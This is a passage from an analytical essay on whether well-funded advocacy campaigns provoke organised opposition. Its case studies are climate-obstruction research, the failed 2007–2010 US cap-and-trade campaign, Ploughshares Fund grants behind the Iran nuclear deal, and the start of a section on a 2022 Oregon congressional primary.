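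The study did not examine the groups' funding, so it does not show whether a think tank in a country with strict climate laws got its money from a local coal company, an American foundation or its own members. Furuta and Bromley checked whether countries that received more US aid or depended more on US trade were more likely to have such groups, and found no significant link. But neither measure includes private grants from American donors, which could have spread the movement.

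### Economic interest or cultural reaction

Researchers disagree about what these organizations are defending. Brulle and Riley Dunlap, writing for the American Sociological Association, argue that it is mainly corporate interests. They say companies fought to keep a profitable energy system, and people who opposed government regulation on principle joined them. *Climate Obstruction* (2025), a book by more than 100 scholars, makes a similar argument. The Climate Social Science Network's *Climate Obstruction* page summarizes the book's argument as "climate policy has been sabotaged," chiefly by fossil fuel, agricultural and other high-carbon industries.

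Furuta and Bromley put more weight on identity. They argue that climate policies make the issue prominent and give people who feel threatened by it something to organize against. Groups with little else in common, from libertarian institutes to sheep farmers' associations, then start to see each other as allies. Bromley says that some now align with movements against vaccines or in favor of traditional gender roles. Jacques and Dunlap offer some support from the groups' own writing. In the 108 books they studied, specific claims about temperature or carbon dioxide rested on a broader hostility to environmentalism, which the books presented as a threat to capitalism, freedom and the Western way of life.

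The negative result for oil may be weaker evidence against the economic account than it looks. Furuta and Bromley counted nonprofits and excluded companies and government agencies. In a country where the state owns the oil industry, the ministry can block a climate law itself and doesn't need a think tank. Oil revenue is also a poor proxy for the utilities, coal, steel and railroad industries that dominated the Global Climate Coalition.

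Both accounts predict the study's main result, which is a more basic problem. A coal company has no reason to pay for opposition where nobody is proposing to limit coal, so economic self-interest should also produce more opposition in countries with stronger policies. Separating the two accounts would require testing whether strong policy provokes more opposition in countries with more to lose from it. The published models include policy and economic interest only as separate factors, so they do not test this. Furuta himself told Stanford that energy and agricultural interests are "certainly involved."

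The two explanations may fit different periods. In the 1990s the opposition's most effective arguments were about cost, and its money came from companies that expected to pay. The cultural explanation better fits groups founded later in countries with little fossil fuel production, and think tanks whose supporters cared about regulation in general. The difference matters to advocates because the two kinds of opponent respond differently to concessions. A utility may drop its opposition if a bill compensates it, as the model of strategic restraint would predict, but someone who regards climate policy as an attack on a way of life has less reason to accept such a deal.

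### What the opponents were responding to

The evidence strongly suggests that the prospect of regulation provoked the American opposition of the 1990s. The coalition's income quadrupled between 1994 and 1997, as binding limits came closer, and members stopped giving when the limits no longer seemed likely. Its support for the 1992 treaty is especially strong evidence, since an organization formed to counter environmental advocates would have had little reason to back an agreement they had worked for. However, Brulle did not compare the coalition's budget with foundation grants to climate groups, so both may have risen together.

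The coalition's choice of targets fits the same explanation. It lobbied senators and treaty negotiators, and in 1996 it joined an attack on the scientist Ben Santer. Santer had led the chapter on human influence in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and that chapter had strengthened the case for binding limits.

The coalition's stated reasons deserve less trust. It told the public that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts, and it kept saying so after its own scientists told it in a December 1995 memo that human-caused warming was established and that virtually all the contrarian arguments were false. Its warnings about cost were probably closer to its members' real concerns, though it exaggerated those too. A researcher who helped write its economic studies later said that they deliberately left out much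 of the cost of failing to act.

In the contest model, the coalition was an entrant with a low fixed cost. Its members already belonged to trade associations with Washington offices, and the manufacturers' association housed the new group for its first two years. An industry this well organized can respond to a threat long before donors have built a large campaign. Later entrants faced even lower costs, because coalitions such as the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity could copy the first one's methods.

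None of this evidence shows how much opposition spending changes in response to climate philanthropy. Foundation funding for cutting emissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), but the 2021 study's estimates of opposition spending stop in 2018, and Truthout's range for 2020 to 2022 is too wide to reveal even a doubling. *Climate Policy Obstruction on the Right and the Far Right* (Plehwe, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that obstruction has become better funded as climate action has spread around the world. That increase could be a response to more climate funding, more climate policy or both.

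Donors have since become targets themselves. In October 2025 the conservative group Americans for Public Trust published a report on five foreign charities that had funded more than 150 US organizations. That December, 26 state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate two climate groups under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people acting for foreign interests to register. A follow-up letter published in February by the Nebraska Attorney General (2026) requested investigations of 37 more organizations, all funded by the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British charity. The stated complaint is the funding itself, and the groups could have avoided this legal risk by refusing foreign grants. But these attacks came more than 35 years after industry first organized, so they cannot explain why the opposition began.

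## The US cap-and-trade campaign, 2007 to 2010

Between 2007 and 2010, foundations and environmental groups ran an expensive campaign for a US law limiting carbon emissions. They lost, and the Republican Party was more hostile to climate policy afterward. Because the campaign centered on one bill, the timing of the advocates' spending can be compared with the timing of the opposition. This comparison is rarely possible with the tax records of think tanks that work on many issues.

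### The plan and its funding

Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, paid for California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007), a report on how philanthropy could best slow global warming. One of its main recommendations was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that companies can trade, and lowers the limit over time. Skocpol (2013) writes in *Naming the Problem* that donors were giving about $200 million a year to the report's priorities, that the report called for another $600 million a year, and that major foundations then committed more than $1.1 billion over five years through a new foundation, ClimateWorks. Hewlett's share was $500 million, the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*.

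Donors probably spent far less on the American bill than the $1.1 billion commitment, which covered several countries and many kinds of work. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet (2011) examined 1,248 grants worth $368 million that nine foundations made between 2008 and 2010, and linked $39 million of this to cap and trade. Some foundations' records were missing, so the true figure is probably higher.

The campaign worked mainly through the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that launched publicly in 2007. Members paid $100,000 a year and negotiated a detailed proposal, which they published in January 2009. Most of the environmental groups were charities and faced tight limits on lobbying that did not apply to partners such as General Electric and Duke Energy. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013)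 explains that the groups also expected business to bring in Republican votes, which they needed because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably opposed carbon controls.

Other organizations worked to win public support. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced a $300 million persuasion campaign in 2008, and a coalition called Clean Energy Works placed about 200 field organizers in the states. Estimates of the coalition's advertising spending differ widely. Skocpol gives about $50 million, while Nisbet found only a news report of $3 million over a few months.

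The resulting bill, named after Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, passed the House by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. A Senate version needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but no Republican senator would support it, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up seeking the votes in July 2010.

### Which opponents were already there

Industry had been lobbying against carbon limits for almost two decades. When the Senate first voted on a climate bill in 2003, about 150 industry groups and companies lobbied on it, compared with only nine environmental organizations, according to a Center for Public Integrity count that Nisbet cites. By the end of 2009, 1,160 groups were lobbying on climate legislation, though many of the newcomers supported the bill or wanted changes to it.

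Republicans in Congress had also turned against environmental legislation well before the campaign. Skocpol tracked the scores, from 0 to 100, that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives legislators for their votes. The average gap between the parties was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Most of this widening had happened by 2000, seven years before *Design to Win*. Senator John McCain, the Republican environmentalists most hoped to win over, had moved close to his party's leaders by 2007, when he was seeking its presidential nomination.

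Hostile television coverage grew in February 2007, when a United Nations report called warming unequivocal and Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Academy Awards. Skocpol draws on a study by the political scientist Frederick Mayer, who found that Fox News described the UN report neutrally on the day of its release but that evening began presenting climate science as a hoax. Public concern peaked in mid-2007 and then fell, most sharply among Republicans. The hostile coverage looks like a reaction to advocacy's success with the public. It began six months before *Design to Win* and more than a year before Gore announced his $300 million, so neither could have provoked it.

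Nisbet attributes more of the fall in concern to unemployment, and some to Gore, who combined his climate message with attacks on Republicans. The timing supports Skocpol's view of the economy, because concern had begun to fall months before the recession. Gore could still have contributed, and a partisan messenger may have made it easier for broadcasters to treat the issue as partisan.

The best evidence that advocates' money provoked opposition comes from the coal industry. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity used Gore's announced spending, which it took to be $100 million a year, to raise more money from its members. This suggests that the spending itself caused alarm. Nisbet's source is the journalist Eric Pooley, who was interviewing the campaign's leaders at the time. The coal coalition spent $31 million on advertising in 2009.

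Gore's group never came close to its announced budget. It spent $34 million on advertising in 2009 and $115 million in total across 2008 and 2009, so the advocates faced opposition provoked by money they did not have. It is unknown how much of the coal coalition's $31 million was a response to the announced budget. Some of it would surely have been spent anyway, because the coalition's members would have had a strong reason to advertise against any serious bill.

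Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group funded by the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, asked politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Anti-tax groups had long pressed Republicans never to raise taxes, and presenting a carbon limit as a tax brought it under the same rule. A pledge costs little to run, and it commits a politician before anyone has negotiated a bill. Nisbet roughly estimates that Americans for Prosperity and its affiliated charity spent only about $2.4 million on climate and energy in 2009. Skocpol reports that after the 2010 election, Koch-supported Republicans filled key House committees, and that many had signed pledges to oppose cap and trade.

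The Tea Party began in February 2009 after the television commentator Rick Santelli attacked the Obama administration's plan to help homeowners with their mortgages. About 900 local groups eventually formed, with encouragement from Fox News and from national organizations that had campaigned for years against taxes and regulation. That summer protesters confronted House Democrats over health reform and Waxman-Markey. The movement would have existed without the climate campaign, but the House vote gave it members to target for supporting the bill. In the 2010 Republican primaries, Tea Party voters and donors defeated Representative Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade. McCain also faced a primary challenge from the right that year.

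### Lobbying rose and fell with the bill

In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) estimated how much organizations spent lobbying Congress on climate change from 2000 to 2016. He searched the descriptions in federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming," "cap and trade" and "fuel economy," and found 64,162 matching reports. For each sector and year, he multiplied total lobbying spending by the share of reports that matched. The estimates added up to more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Annual spending on climate lobbying stayed below $50 million through 2006 and peaked at $362 million in 2009, the year of the House vote.

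| Congress | Climate lobbying | Climate bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | $58 million | 64 |
| 2003–2004 | $58 million | 80 |
| 2005–2006 | $93 million | 100 |
| 2007–2008 | $443 million | 124 |
| 2009–2010 | $716 million | 248 |
| 2011–2012 | $315 million | 114 |
| 2013–2014 | $229 million | 234 |
| 2015–2016 | $154 million | 92 |

In 2013 and 2014, members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009 and 2010, but lobbying was less than a third as high. None of the bills had much chance of becoming law, because Republicans held the House and President Obama could veto anything that weakened climate policy. Lobbyists were evidently responding to the likelihood of a law rather than to the number of bills.

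The large foundation commitments began in 2008 and were meant to last five years, yet lobbying fell by more than half after the 2010 election. If the donors' spending had been the main trigger, one would expect lobbying to decline more slowly. This comparison is loose, because the foundations could have moved their money away from Congress after the defeat, and nobody has compared foundation spending with lobbying year by year.

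Brulle's totals include spending by both supporters and opponents of climate legislation. Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million over the whole period, but a study he cites found that utilities with a lot of natural gas capacity lobbied for climate legislation in 2009 and 2010, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. He warns against sorting whole industries into supporters and opponents. Fossil fuel companies, utilities, transportation companies and general business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1, and the ratio was roughly constant from 2005 onward. In the contest model, a response elasticity of 1 would produce a constant ratio, but so would both camps reacting to the same bill. Some of the spending on the larger side also supported the bill.

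### How much lobbying changed the odds

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated the effect of corporate lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill's chances of passing. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) reports that they did not trust companies' own statements about whether they stood to gain or lose, so they used share prices. During 2009 and 2010 people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the betting prices gave a running estimate of its chances. Meng and Rode counted a company as an expected winner if its shares tended to rise when those chances improved, and as an expected loser if its shares tended to fall. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes the method.

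Meng and Rode then combined these stakes with lobbying records. A company's lobbying spending was related to how much the bill would change its value. Using a game-theoretic model, they calculated that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent in UC Santa Barbara's account, because the bill's expected losers lobbied more effectively. They estimated the expected social cost at $60 billion in 2018 dollars.

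The $60 billion is the 13-point reduction multiplied by the value of the climate damage the law would have prevented, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion in damage. The damage is valued at the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from each additional ton of carbon dioxide. If the law would have cut emissions less, or if each ton does less harm, the $60 billion would be lower but the 13 points would not change.

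The 13 points depend on stronger assumptions. Investors must have judged the bill's effect on each company roughly correctly, and the betting market must have tracked the bill's real chances. News that moved the odds must not have moved share prices for some other reason, a condition that is hard to meet in a period that included a financial crisis and a fight over health care. The method also covers only publicly traded companies, which excludes Koch Industries, and it cannot measure the Tea Party at all. A different model of how lobbying changes votes could give a different number. We trust the direction of the result more than its exact size.

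The 13 points measure the effect of corporate lobbying compared with no such lobbying. They do not measure how much opposition philanthropic funding provoked, since a coal utility's expected losses depended on the bill, whoever paid for the campaign. emLab suggests a different remedy, giving free permits to carefully chosen companies so that fewer companies lose out. The USCAP groups had already conceded many free permits and still failed. But they were bargaining with companies that had chosen to join, which were not necessarily the ones whose opposition did the most damage.

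### Who outspent whom

Many environmentalists blamed the defeat on their opponents' money. Nisbet, a communication scholar at American University, challenged this in a 2011 report funded by the Nathan Cummings Foundation. He concluded that the effort to pass cap and trade "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history." His figures for 2009 can support either side, depending on which row is used.

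| Nisbet's measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Program spending on all issues | $1.4 billion | $787 million |
| Estimated climate and energy spending | $394 million | $259 million |
| Part of that by groups free to lobby without limit | About $74 million | About $222 million |
| Advertising by main groups, all issues | $48 million | $167 million |
| Lobbying on all issues, including companies | $229 million | $272 million |
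| Donations to House members, two years to June 2009 | $35 million | $4 million |

The dispute was mostly about the second and fifth rows. Opposing groups rarely report what they spend on climate, so Nisbet assigned each a percentage: 10 percent for most think tanks, 25 percent for the US Chamber of Commerce, 50 percent for the American Petroleum Institute and 100 percent for the coal coalition. The result depends on these guesses. If the petroleum institute's share were 100 percent and the Chamber's were 50 percent, the opponents' total would be about $409 million, more than the environmental groups'. The supporters' total also includes about $10 million from Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, which did not support the bill. Neither total includes spending by individual companies.

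The lobbying row has a worse problem, because companies must report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill. Nisbet therefore added up companies' lobbying on every subject, counting all of General Electric's $26 million as support for cap and trade and all of the Chamber's $144 million as opposition, though much of the Chamber's money went to fighting health reform. Environmental groups account for only $13 million of the supporters' $229 million. Four of the companies counted as supporters, which spent $39 million on lobbying between them, left USCAP in February 2010. Some companies belonged to both USCAP and the coal coalition, and Jacob Grumbach argues in a 2015 study, which Brulle cites, that many of them supported the bill as a hedge in case they could not stop climate legislation altogether.

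Critics attacked the report immediately. Grist's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (2011) called its central claims untenable. The expert, Brulle, had been one of five outside reviewers and asked Nisbet to remove his name before publication, according to Time. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) cited the advertising figures and put opponents' advantage at almost 5 to 1 when the image advertising of three oil companies was included.

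Skocpol quotes Brulle as saying that environmentalists have spent more than the countermovement over the decades, but mostly on developing solutions, while the countermovement put everything into politics and culture. This is consistent with his later lobbying study, which found that environmental groups accounted for only 3 percent of climate lobbying.

Nisbet's updated edition, from the summer of 2011, kept the claim about the best-financed cause but qualified much of the evidence for it. It describes the spending figures as approximate and the lobbying totals as measures of each side's capacity for influence, not of spending on the bill. It also notes that only 19 percent of environmental groups' climate money was free of legal limits on lobbying. The evidence can still support the conclusion that the bill's supporters were rich and no longer hopelessly outmatched, but whether they outspent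 opponents on the bill remains unknown.

Nisbet's figures suggest that the campaign's visible spending drew attention for its size but brought less political influence than such a sum would seem to buy. Roger Pielke Jr., another of Nisbet's reviewers, went further and asked whether the *Design to Win* strategy was itself widening the partisan divide and making action less likely (Pielke 2011). The voting scores from the 1990s are a good reason to doubt that the strategy explains most of the divide.

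A 2010 vote in California is also evidence that rich donors do not doom a climate campaign. Proposition 23, a ballot measure backed by oil companies, would have suspended the state's climate law. The law's defenders raised at least $25 million, more than half of it from very wealthy people, including $5 million from the hedge fund manager Thomas Steyer. The measure's supporters raised about $10.6 million. Voters, including many Republicans, rejected the measure by 61 to 39 percent. However, California is a friendly state for environmentalists, and they had the advantage of defending an existing law.

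### A campaign run from the inside

Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, thinks the advocates spent their money on the wrong things. In her account, experts and executives in USCAP wrote the policy while pollsters and advertisers tried to win broad public approval. Few citizens took part in the campaign or knew what the bill would do for them. In a May 2009 poll, 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

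Companies also had the stronger bargaining position. They could negotiate for a favorable bill inside USCAP while paying a trade association to fight the same bill outside it. Because the environmental groups had committed themselves entirely to a deal, they had no such fallback and made repeated concessions.

Her main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010 despite the same Tea Party protests and united Republican opposition. Health reformers had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups with organizers across the country and a budget of about $47 million over two years. More than half came from one foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. When the bill nearly failed in January 2010, local members pressed their own representatives to pass it. Climate advocates had spent more money but had no comparable local network.

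Two cases cannot settle the matter, and these two differed in other ways. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades, and special budget rules let them finish it with a simple majority in the Senate. The climate bill needed 60 votes and divided Democrats by region. Leaders of the USCAP groups preferred to blame the recession or Obama's choice to put health care first. Local organizing might not have moved a senator from a coal state. Still, the health care campaign was large and openly funded, and it won despite intense opposition, which is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that such campaigns fail because they provoke opposition.

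Skocpol writes that the climate campaign "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies" and left them stronger for later battles. Her chronology suggests that most of these enemies were already in place, so her claim that the campaign strengthened them is more convincing than her claim that it provoked them. By the end of 2010, opponents had local activists, a list of defeated moderates and a Republican House. Representative Fred Upton, who had called climate change a serious problem, renounced his earlier statements to stay in line for a committee chairmanship, and joined Americans for Prosperity in suing to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases. The advocates had lost their bill and now had to defend regulatory powers that predated the campaign.

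## The Ploughshares Fund and the Iran nuclear agreement

The campaign for the Iran nuclear agreement had a small fraction of the climate campaign's money, and it won its fight in Congress. The United States and five other powers reached the agreement with Iran on July 14, 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from economic sanctions. The Ploughshares Fund financed many of the American groups that argued for the agreement. Its grants became a political issue only in May 2016, eight months after Congress voted, so opposition to the policy is easier to separate from anger at the campaign's funders here than in the climate cases.

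Ploughshares was a small foundation with a budget of about $8 million a year, including $5.5 million in grants, according to its president in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Joe Cirincione on October 15, 2014* (2014). Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* estimates that foundations spent about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons issues, mostly on research and graduate education, and identifies Ploughshares as the largest funder of advocacy. One of Ploughshares' backers, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, also made a peaceful settlement with Iran its main nuclear goal.

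### What the grants paid for

Ploughshares has given slightly different totals for its Iran work. In August 2015 it put the figure at $11 million over six years, according to the New York Times report *Lobbying Fight Over Iran Nuclear Deal Centers on Democrats* (Davis, 2015). Its later account of how the campaign won gives more than $11 million in grants over five years, and its *Annual Report 2016* (Ploughshares Fund, 2016) describes a "five-year, $12 million campaign." The highest figure may include staff costs or later grants. All three totals work out to about $2 million a year, roughly 40 percent of what Ploughshares gave away in 2014.

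The Associated Press listed some of the foundation's 2015 grants in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Group that helped sell Iran nuke deal also funded media*. J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, received $576,500 to advocate for the agreement. The National Iranian American Council received more than $281,000. Among the expert organizations, the Arms Control Association received $282,500, the Brookings Institution $225,000 and the Atlantic Council $182,500, partly for nuclear work unrelated to Iran. Princeton University received $70,000 to support the work of a former Iranian ambassador who had been a spokesman on his country's nuclear program.

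The media grants were smaller. National Public Radio (NPR), which gets a small part of its budget from Congress, received $100,000 for reporting on nuclear security, including Iran's program. The Center for Public Integrity received $70,000, but its chief executive said none of it paid for coverage of the agreement. A nonprofit associated with The Nation magazine had a one-year grant for reporting on US policy toward Iran.

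Ploughshares made grants and, by its own account, built a network of more than 85 organizations and 200 individuals. Davis found that the coalition met every week in the foundation's Washington conference room to plan advertising, letters and petitions. Ploughshares later said that it had funded about one-eighth of the members of its Iran strategy group during the previous five years.

### The opposition in the summer of 2015

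The largest opposition group, Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran, appeared three days after the agreement. Associated Press' *Pro-Israel Lobby Backs Group to Fight Iranian Nuclear Deal* (2015) reports that it was backed by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the most powerful pro-Israel lobby in Washington. It was a dark-money 501(c)(4). Four former Democratic senators advised it, according to The Intercept's *Former Democratic Senators Advised Group Funding Anti-Muslim Extremist Frank Gaffney* (2017). They were useful because the campaign targeted undecided Democrats.

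AIPAC and the new group planned to spend between $20 million and $40 million, according to an August radio report carried by WYSU (2015). Clifton reports in *AIPAC Gave $60K to Architect of Trump's Muslim Ban* that the group's tax filing lists $18 million for media, $8.35 million for telephone programs and $58,200 for surveys, a total of about $26.4 million. Clifton had earlier checked more than 700 broadcasters' disclosures and found at least $14.5 million in television advertising between mid-July and mid-September. Three other opposition groups together spent less than $260,000 on broadcast advertising in the same period.

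| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for summer 2015 | J Street: $5 million | Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran: $20–40 million |
| Reported spending | Ploughshares: $11–12 million over five or six years | Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran: about $26 million, mostly over one summer |
| Lobbying in the previous year | J Street: $400,000 | AIPAC: $3 million |

The lobbying figures come from WNYC's *After Iran Deal Defeat, How Do Pro-Israel Lobbyists Regain Clout?*. The supporters' sums overlap because J Street was a Ploughshares grantee. Neither column is complete, and the table leaves out the White House's campaign for the agreement and the Israeli government's campaign against it. An Israeli official told Davis that the country's ambassador had met more than 60 members of Congress in a month.

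By the tests that separate the causes of opposition, this was a response to the policy. The agreement would almost certainly have met the same opponents if Ploughshares had never made a grant. Ploughshares had been spending about $2 million a year on Iran for several years before Citizens for a Nuclear Free Iran existed. The agreement was the obvious trigger, although the group had surely been preparing, since it was able to start a national advertising campaign within three days. Other opponents were already active. In March 2015, during the negotiations, one group spent $1.4 million on advertisements aimed at Senator Chuck Schumer and other key senators, according to *US Lobby Groups Try To Squash Iran Deal Despite Public Support*, a post on an antiwar blog. AIPAC had worked against Iran for two decades.

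The clearest example of one side reacting to the other's money came from the advocates. Ploughshares says it "surged funding" to its network in the last months of the campaign to counter the millions that wealthy opponents were spending.

### Why the better-funded side lost

In the basic contest formula, advocates spending $5 million against $26 million would have about a 16 percent chance of success. The formula doesn't account for how much the rules of Congress favored the advocates. President Obama had made the agreement a political commitment rather than a treaty, so he did not need the Senate's consent. A law passed that spring let Congress review the agreement, but to block it, opponents had to pass a resolution of disapproval and, if Obama vetoed it, override the veto with a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

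On September 10, 2015, four Democrats joined all 54 Republicans in the Senate, giving opponents of the agreement 58 votes, two short of the 60 they needed to end a filibuster, so the president never had to use his veto. The 60-vote rule, which had stopped the climate bill in 2010, now protected a policy that the Ploughshares Fund's grantees supported. *The power of coalitions* (Mirijam Koch, 2023), a study of lobbying on Iran sanctions from 2007 to 2016, reports that 94 percent of House Democrats voted against Republican efforts to block the agreement.

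This was a sharp change from the four previous Congresses, when about 95 percent of House members' votes on Iran measures favored sanctions. Koch, who interviewed 21 lobbyists and congressional staff members, argues that advocates of diplomacy helped Democrats change position by giving the president outside support he could point to. She also attributes the change partly to Obama's own backing and to international events. Lobbyists usually do well when they want what the president wants, so it is hard to tell how much the grants added.

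Ploughshares was less cautious. Its board chair wrote in the *Annual Report 2015* that civil society had played an "absolutely critical role." A year later, its executive director gave most of the credit to the administration and its allies in Congress, but still thought the network might have made the difference. A foundation writing to its donors has good reason to claim as much credit as it plausibly can, but these claims soon caused Ploughshares trouble.

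AIPAC lost the vote but may have gained financially from the fight. Clifton (2016) reports in *Did AIPAC Pocket Its Iran Deal Fundraising Revenue?* that AIPAC's charitable arm raised more than $80 million in the tax year that ended in September 2015, nearly $27 million more than the year before, while its spending rose by only about $700,000. Clifton is a persistent critic of AIPAC, and the accounts do not show why people gave. But WNYC reports that AIPAC's membership and fundraising also jumped after three earlier defeats.

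### The controversy of May 2016

Ploughshares' role was publicly known during the debate. Davis reported the $11 million and the weekly meetings in The New York Times more than three weeks before the Senate vote, and described the agreement's supporters as an "echo chamber." A hostile blog post that September, *Ploughshares Money Behind Iran Deal* (2015), cited grants to J Street, the Atlantic Council and others as evidence against those groups. But the grants remained a minor issue in a dispute about Iran, Israel and the risk of war.

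That changed on May 5, 2016, when The New York Times Magazine published *The Aspiring Novelist Who Became Obama's Foreign-Policy Guru* (Samuels, 2016), a profile of Ben Rhodes, Obama's deputy national security adviser for strategic communications. Rhodes said his team had worked out "how to use outside groups like Ploughshares." When Samuels asked about the many experts who had begun praising the agreement, Rhodes replied, "We created an echo chamber." Critics could now describe the foundation's grantees as part of a White House operation to mislead the public.

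The Associated Press story about the NPR grant followed later that month, based mainly on the annual report in which Ploughshares had celebrated its victory. Representative Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican who opposed the agreement, called the foundation's links to the media "tremendously troubling" and complained that NPR had refused to interview him. The Hudson Institute's *Ploughshares and the Iran Deal Echo Chamber* treated the grant as part of an effort to support the White House. The Republican-controlled House Oversight Committee also tried to summon Rhodes to a hearing on "White House Narratives on the Iran Nuclear Deal," but he refused to attend. The hearing targeted the administration, and the profile would have been reason enough to hold it even without the grants.

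Ploughshares replied that opponents who had lost in Congress were now trying to discredit everyone who had beaten them, and that those opponents had "vastly outspent" the agreement's supporters. The available figures support the claim about spending. Ploughshares also said that foundations commonly pay for coverage of neglected subjects and that it had never sought to influence what its media grantees published. NPR said that it kept its journalists strictly separate from its funders.

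NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, who examined complaints independently of the newsroom, concluded in her column for NPR (2016) that the network had not taken money in return for favorable coverage. Her office reviewed 254 stories broadcast since January 2015 and classed 118 as neutral. The other 136 quoted 160 people in favor of the agreement and 102 against it. This imbalance is weak evidence that the grant affected coverage, because Jensen did not compare NPR with networks that had no Ploughshares money. She also found that opponents in Congress had been well represented. NPR had first said it had no record of Pompeo's requests, but it confirmed to Jensen that it had booked him for an interview and then canceled.

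Jensen was more critical of NPR's failure to disclose its links to Ploughshares. NPR had taken $700,000 from the foundation since its 2006 fiscal year, and its own annual reports omitted two of the grants. An NPR spokeswoman once told the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that the network had never received any Ploughshares money. NPR had also broadcast many experts from Ploughshares-funded groups without telling listeners about the connection. Jensen thought the coalition was so large that reporters could hardly have covered the story without such people. If Ploughshares influenced the coverage at all, it probably did so by funding the experts journalists called, rather than through a $100,000 grant to NPR.

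The known consequences for the advocates were modest. Jensen suggested that NPR consider refusing future grants tied so closely to a disputed subject. Poynter (2018) reported that NPR became more open about its grants and set up a system for disclosing sensitive ones in related stories. The agreement remained in force for the rest of Obama's term. The damage to the experts' reputations is harder to judge because most of their critics had opposed the agreement from the start. Critics later made similar charges about donor-funded AI policy staff in Washington.

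### The US withdrawal in 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. No known evidence links that decision to the Ploughshares grants or to the controversy over them, and the earlier history makes a large effect unlikely. Every Republican senator had opposed the agreement in September 2015, before most people had heard of the grants. Trump had threatened to tear it up before he took office. Because the agreement was not a treaty, Obama had been able to secure it with the support of a minority of senators, and Trump could leave it without asking Congress.

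Pompeo is the closest link between the controversy and the withdrawal. He had promoted the charge about NPR in 2016, and he became secretary of state less than two weeks before the withdrawal. But he had criticized the agreement well before the controversy, so his role in the government doesn't show that the grants changed anyone's mind. He repeated the charge in January 2020, saying that NPR had received undisclosed money from Ploughshares in 2015. The foundation called this false and pointed out that it had published the grant in its annual report.

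## Pandemic-prevention money in an Oregon primary, 2022

In the spring of 2022, Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who ran on pandemic prevention, sought the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. A super PAC financed mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support him, and he lost by two to one. Unlike in the Iran debate, the donor's money was an issue for almost the whole campaign, while hardly anyone objected to the policy the donor wanted to advance.

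### The candidate and his backers

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, Oregon, went to Yale Law School and later studied the risks of AI at Oxford. He began studying pandemics in 2015 and helped write a policy that became part of a White House prevention plan, according to *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022). Congress then dropped the plan from its 2021 infrastructure bill, and Flynn gave that as a key reason for running.

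Flynn had close links to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had paid him about $43,000 in 2021 for contract work on pandemic prevention, according to the Clerk of the House of Representatives' *Financial Disclosure Report* (2022). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who awarded Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants, had once been his boss. In *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated to pandemic prevention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Snyder-Beattie urged readers to give Flynn's campaign the legal maximum. The campaign spent $1.15 million, most of it raised outside Oregon.

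Bankman-Fried's contribution was far larger. He was already a major funder of Guarding Against Pandemics, a dark-money advocacy group that his brother Gabe ran. In January 2022 a new super PAC, Protect Our Future, said it would support candidates who took pandemic planning seriously. It spent $24.2 million that year, nearly half of it on Flynn's race. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which compiles Federal Election Commission filings, lists $10,452,690 spent in support of Flynn, beginning on February 22, and $935,705 spent against his strongest rival, state representative Andrea Salinas.

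Protect Our Future also paid for a second super PAC's work. Justice Unites Us, whose stated aim was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Because it began spending only in April, it did not have to name its donor until May 20, three days after the primary. Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022) reports that it first named a health care group that knew nothing about the donation. After the newspaper asked, Justice Unites Us named Protect Our Future as its only donor and called the first entry a typo.

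### How the opposition grew

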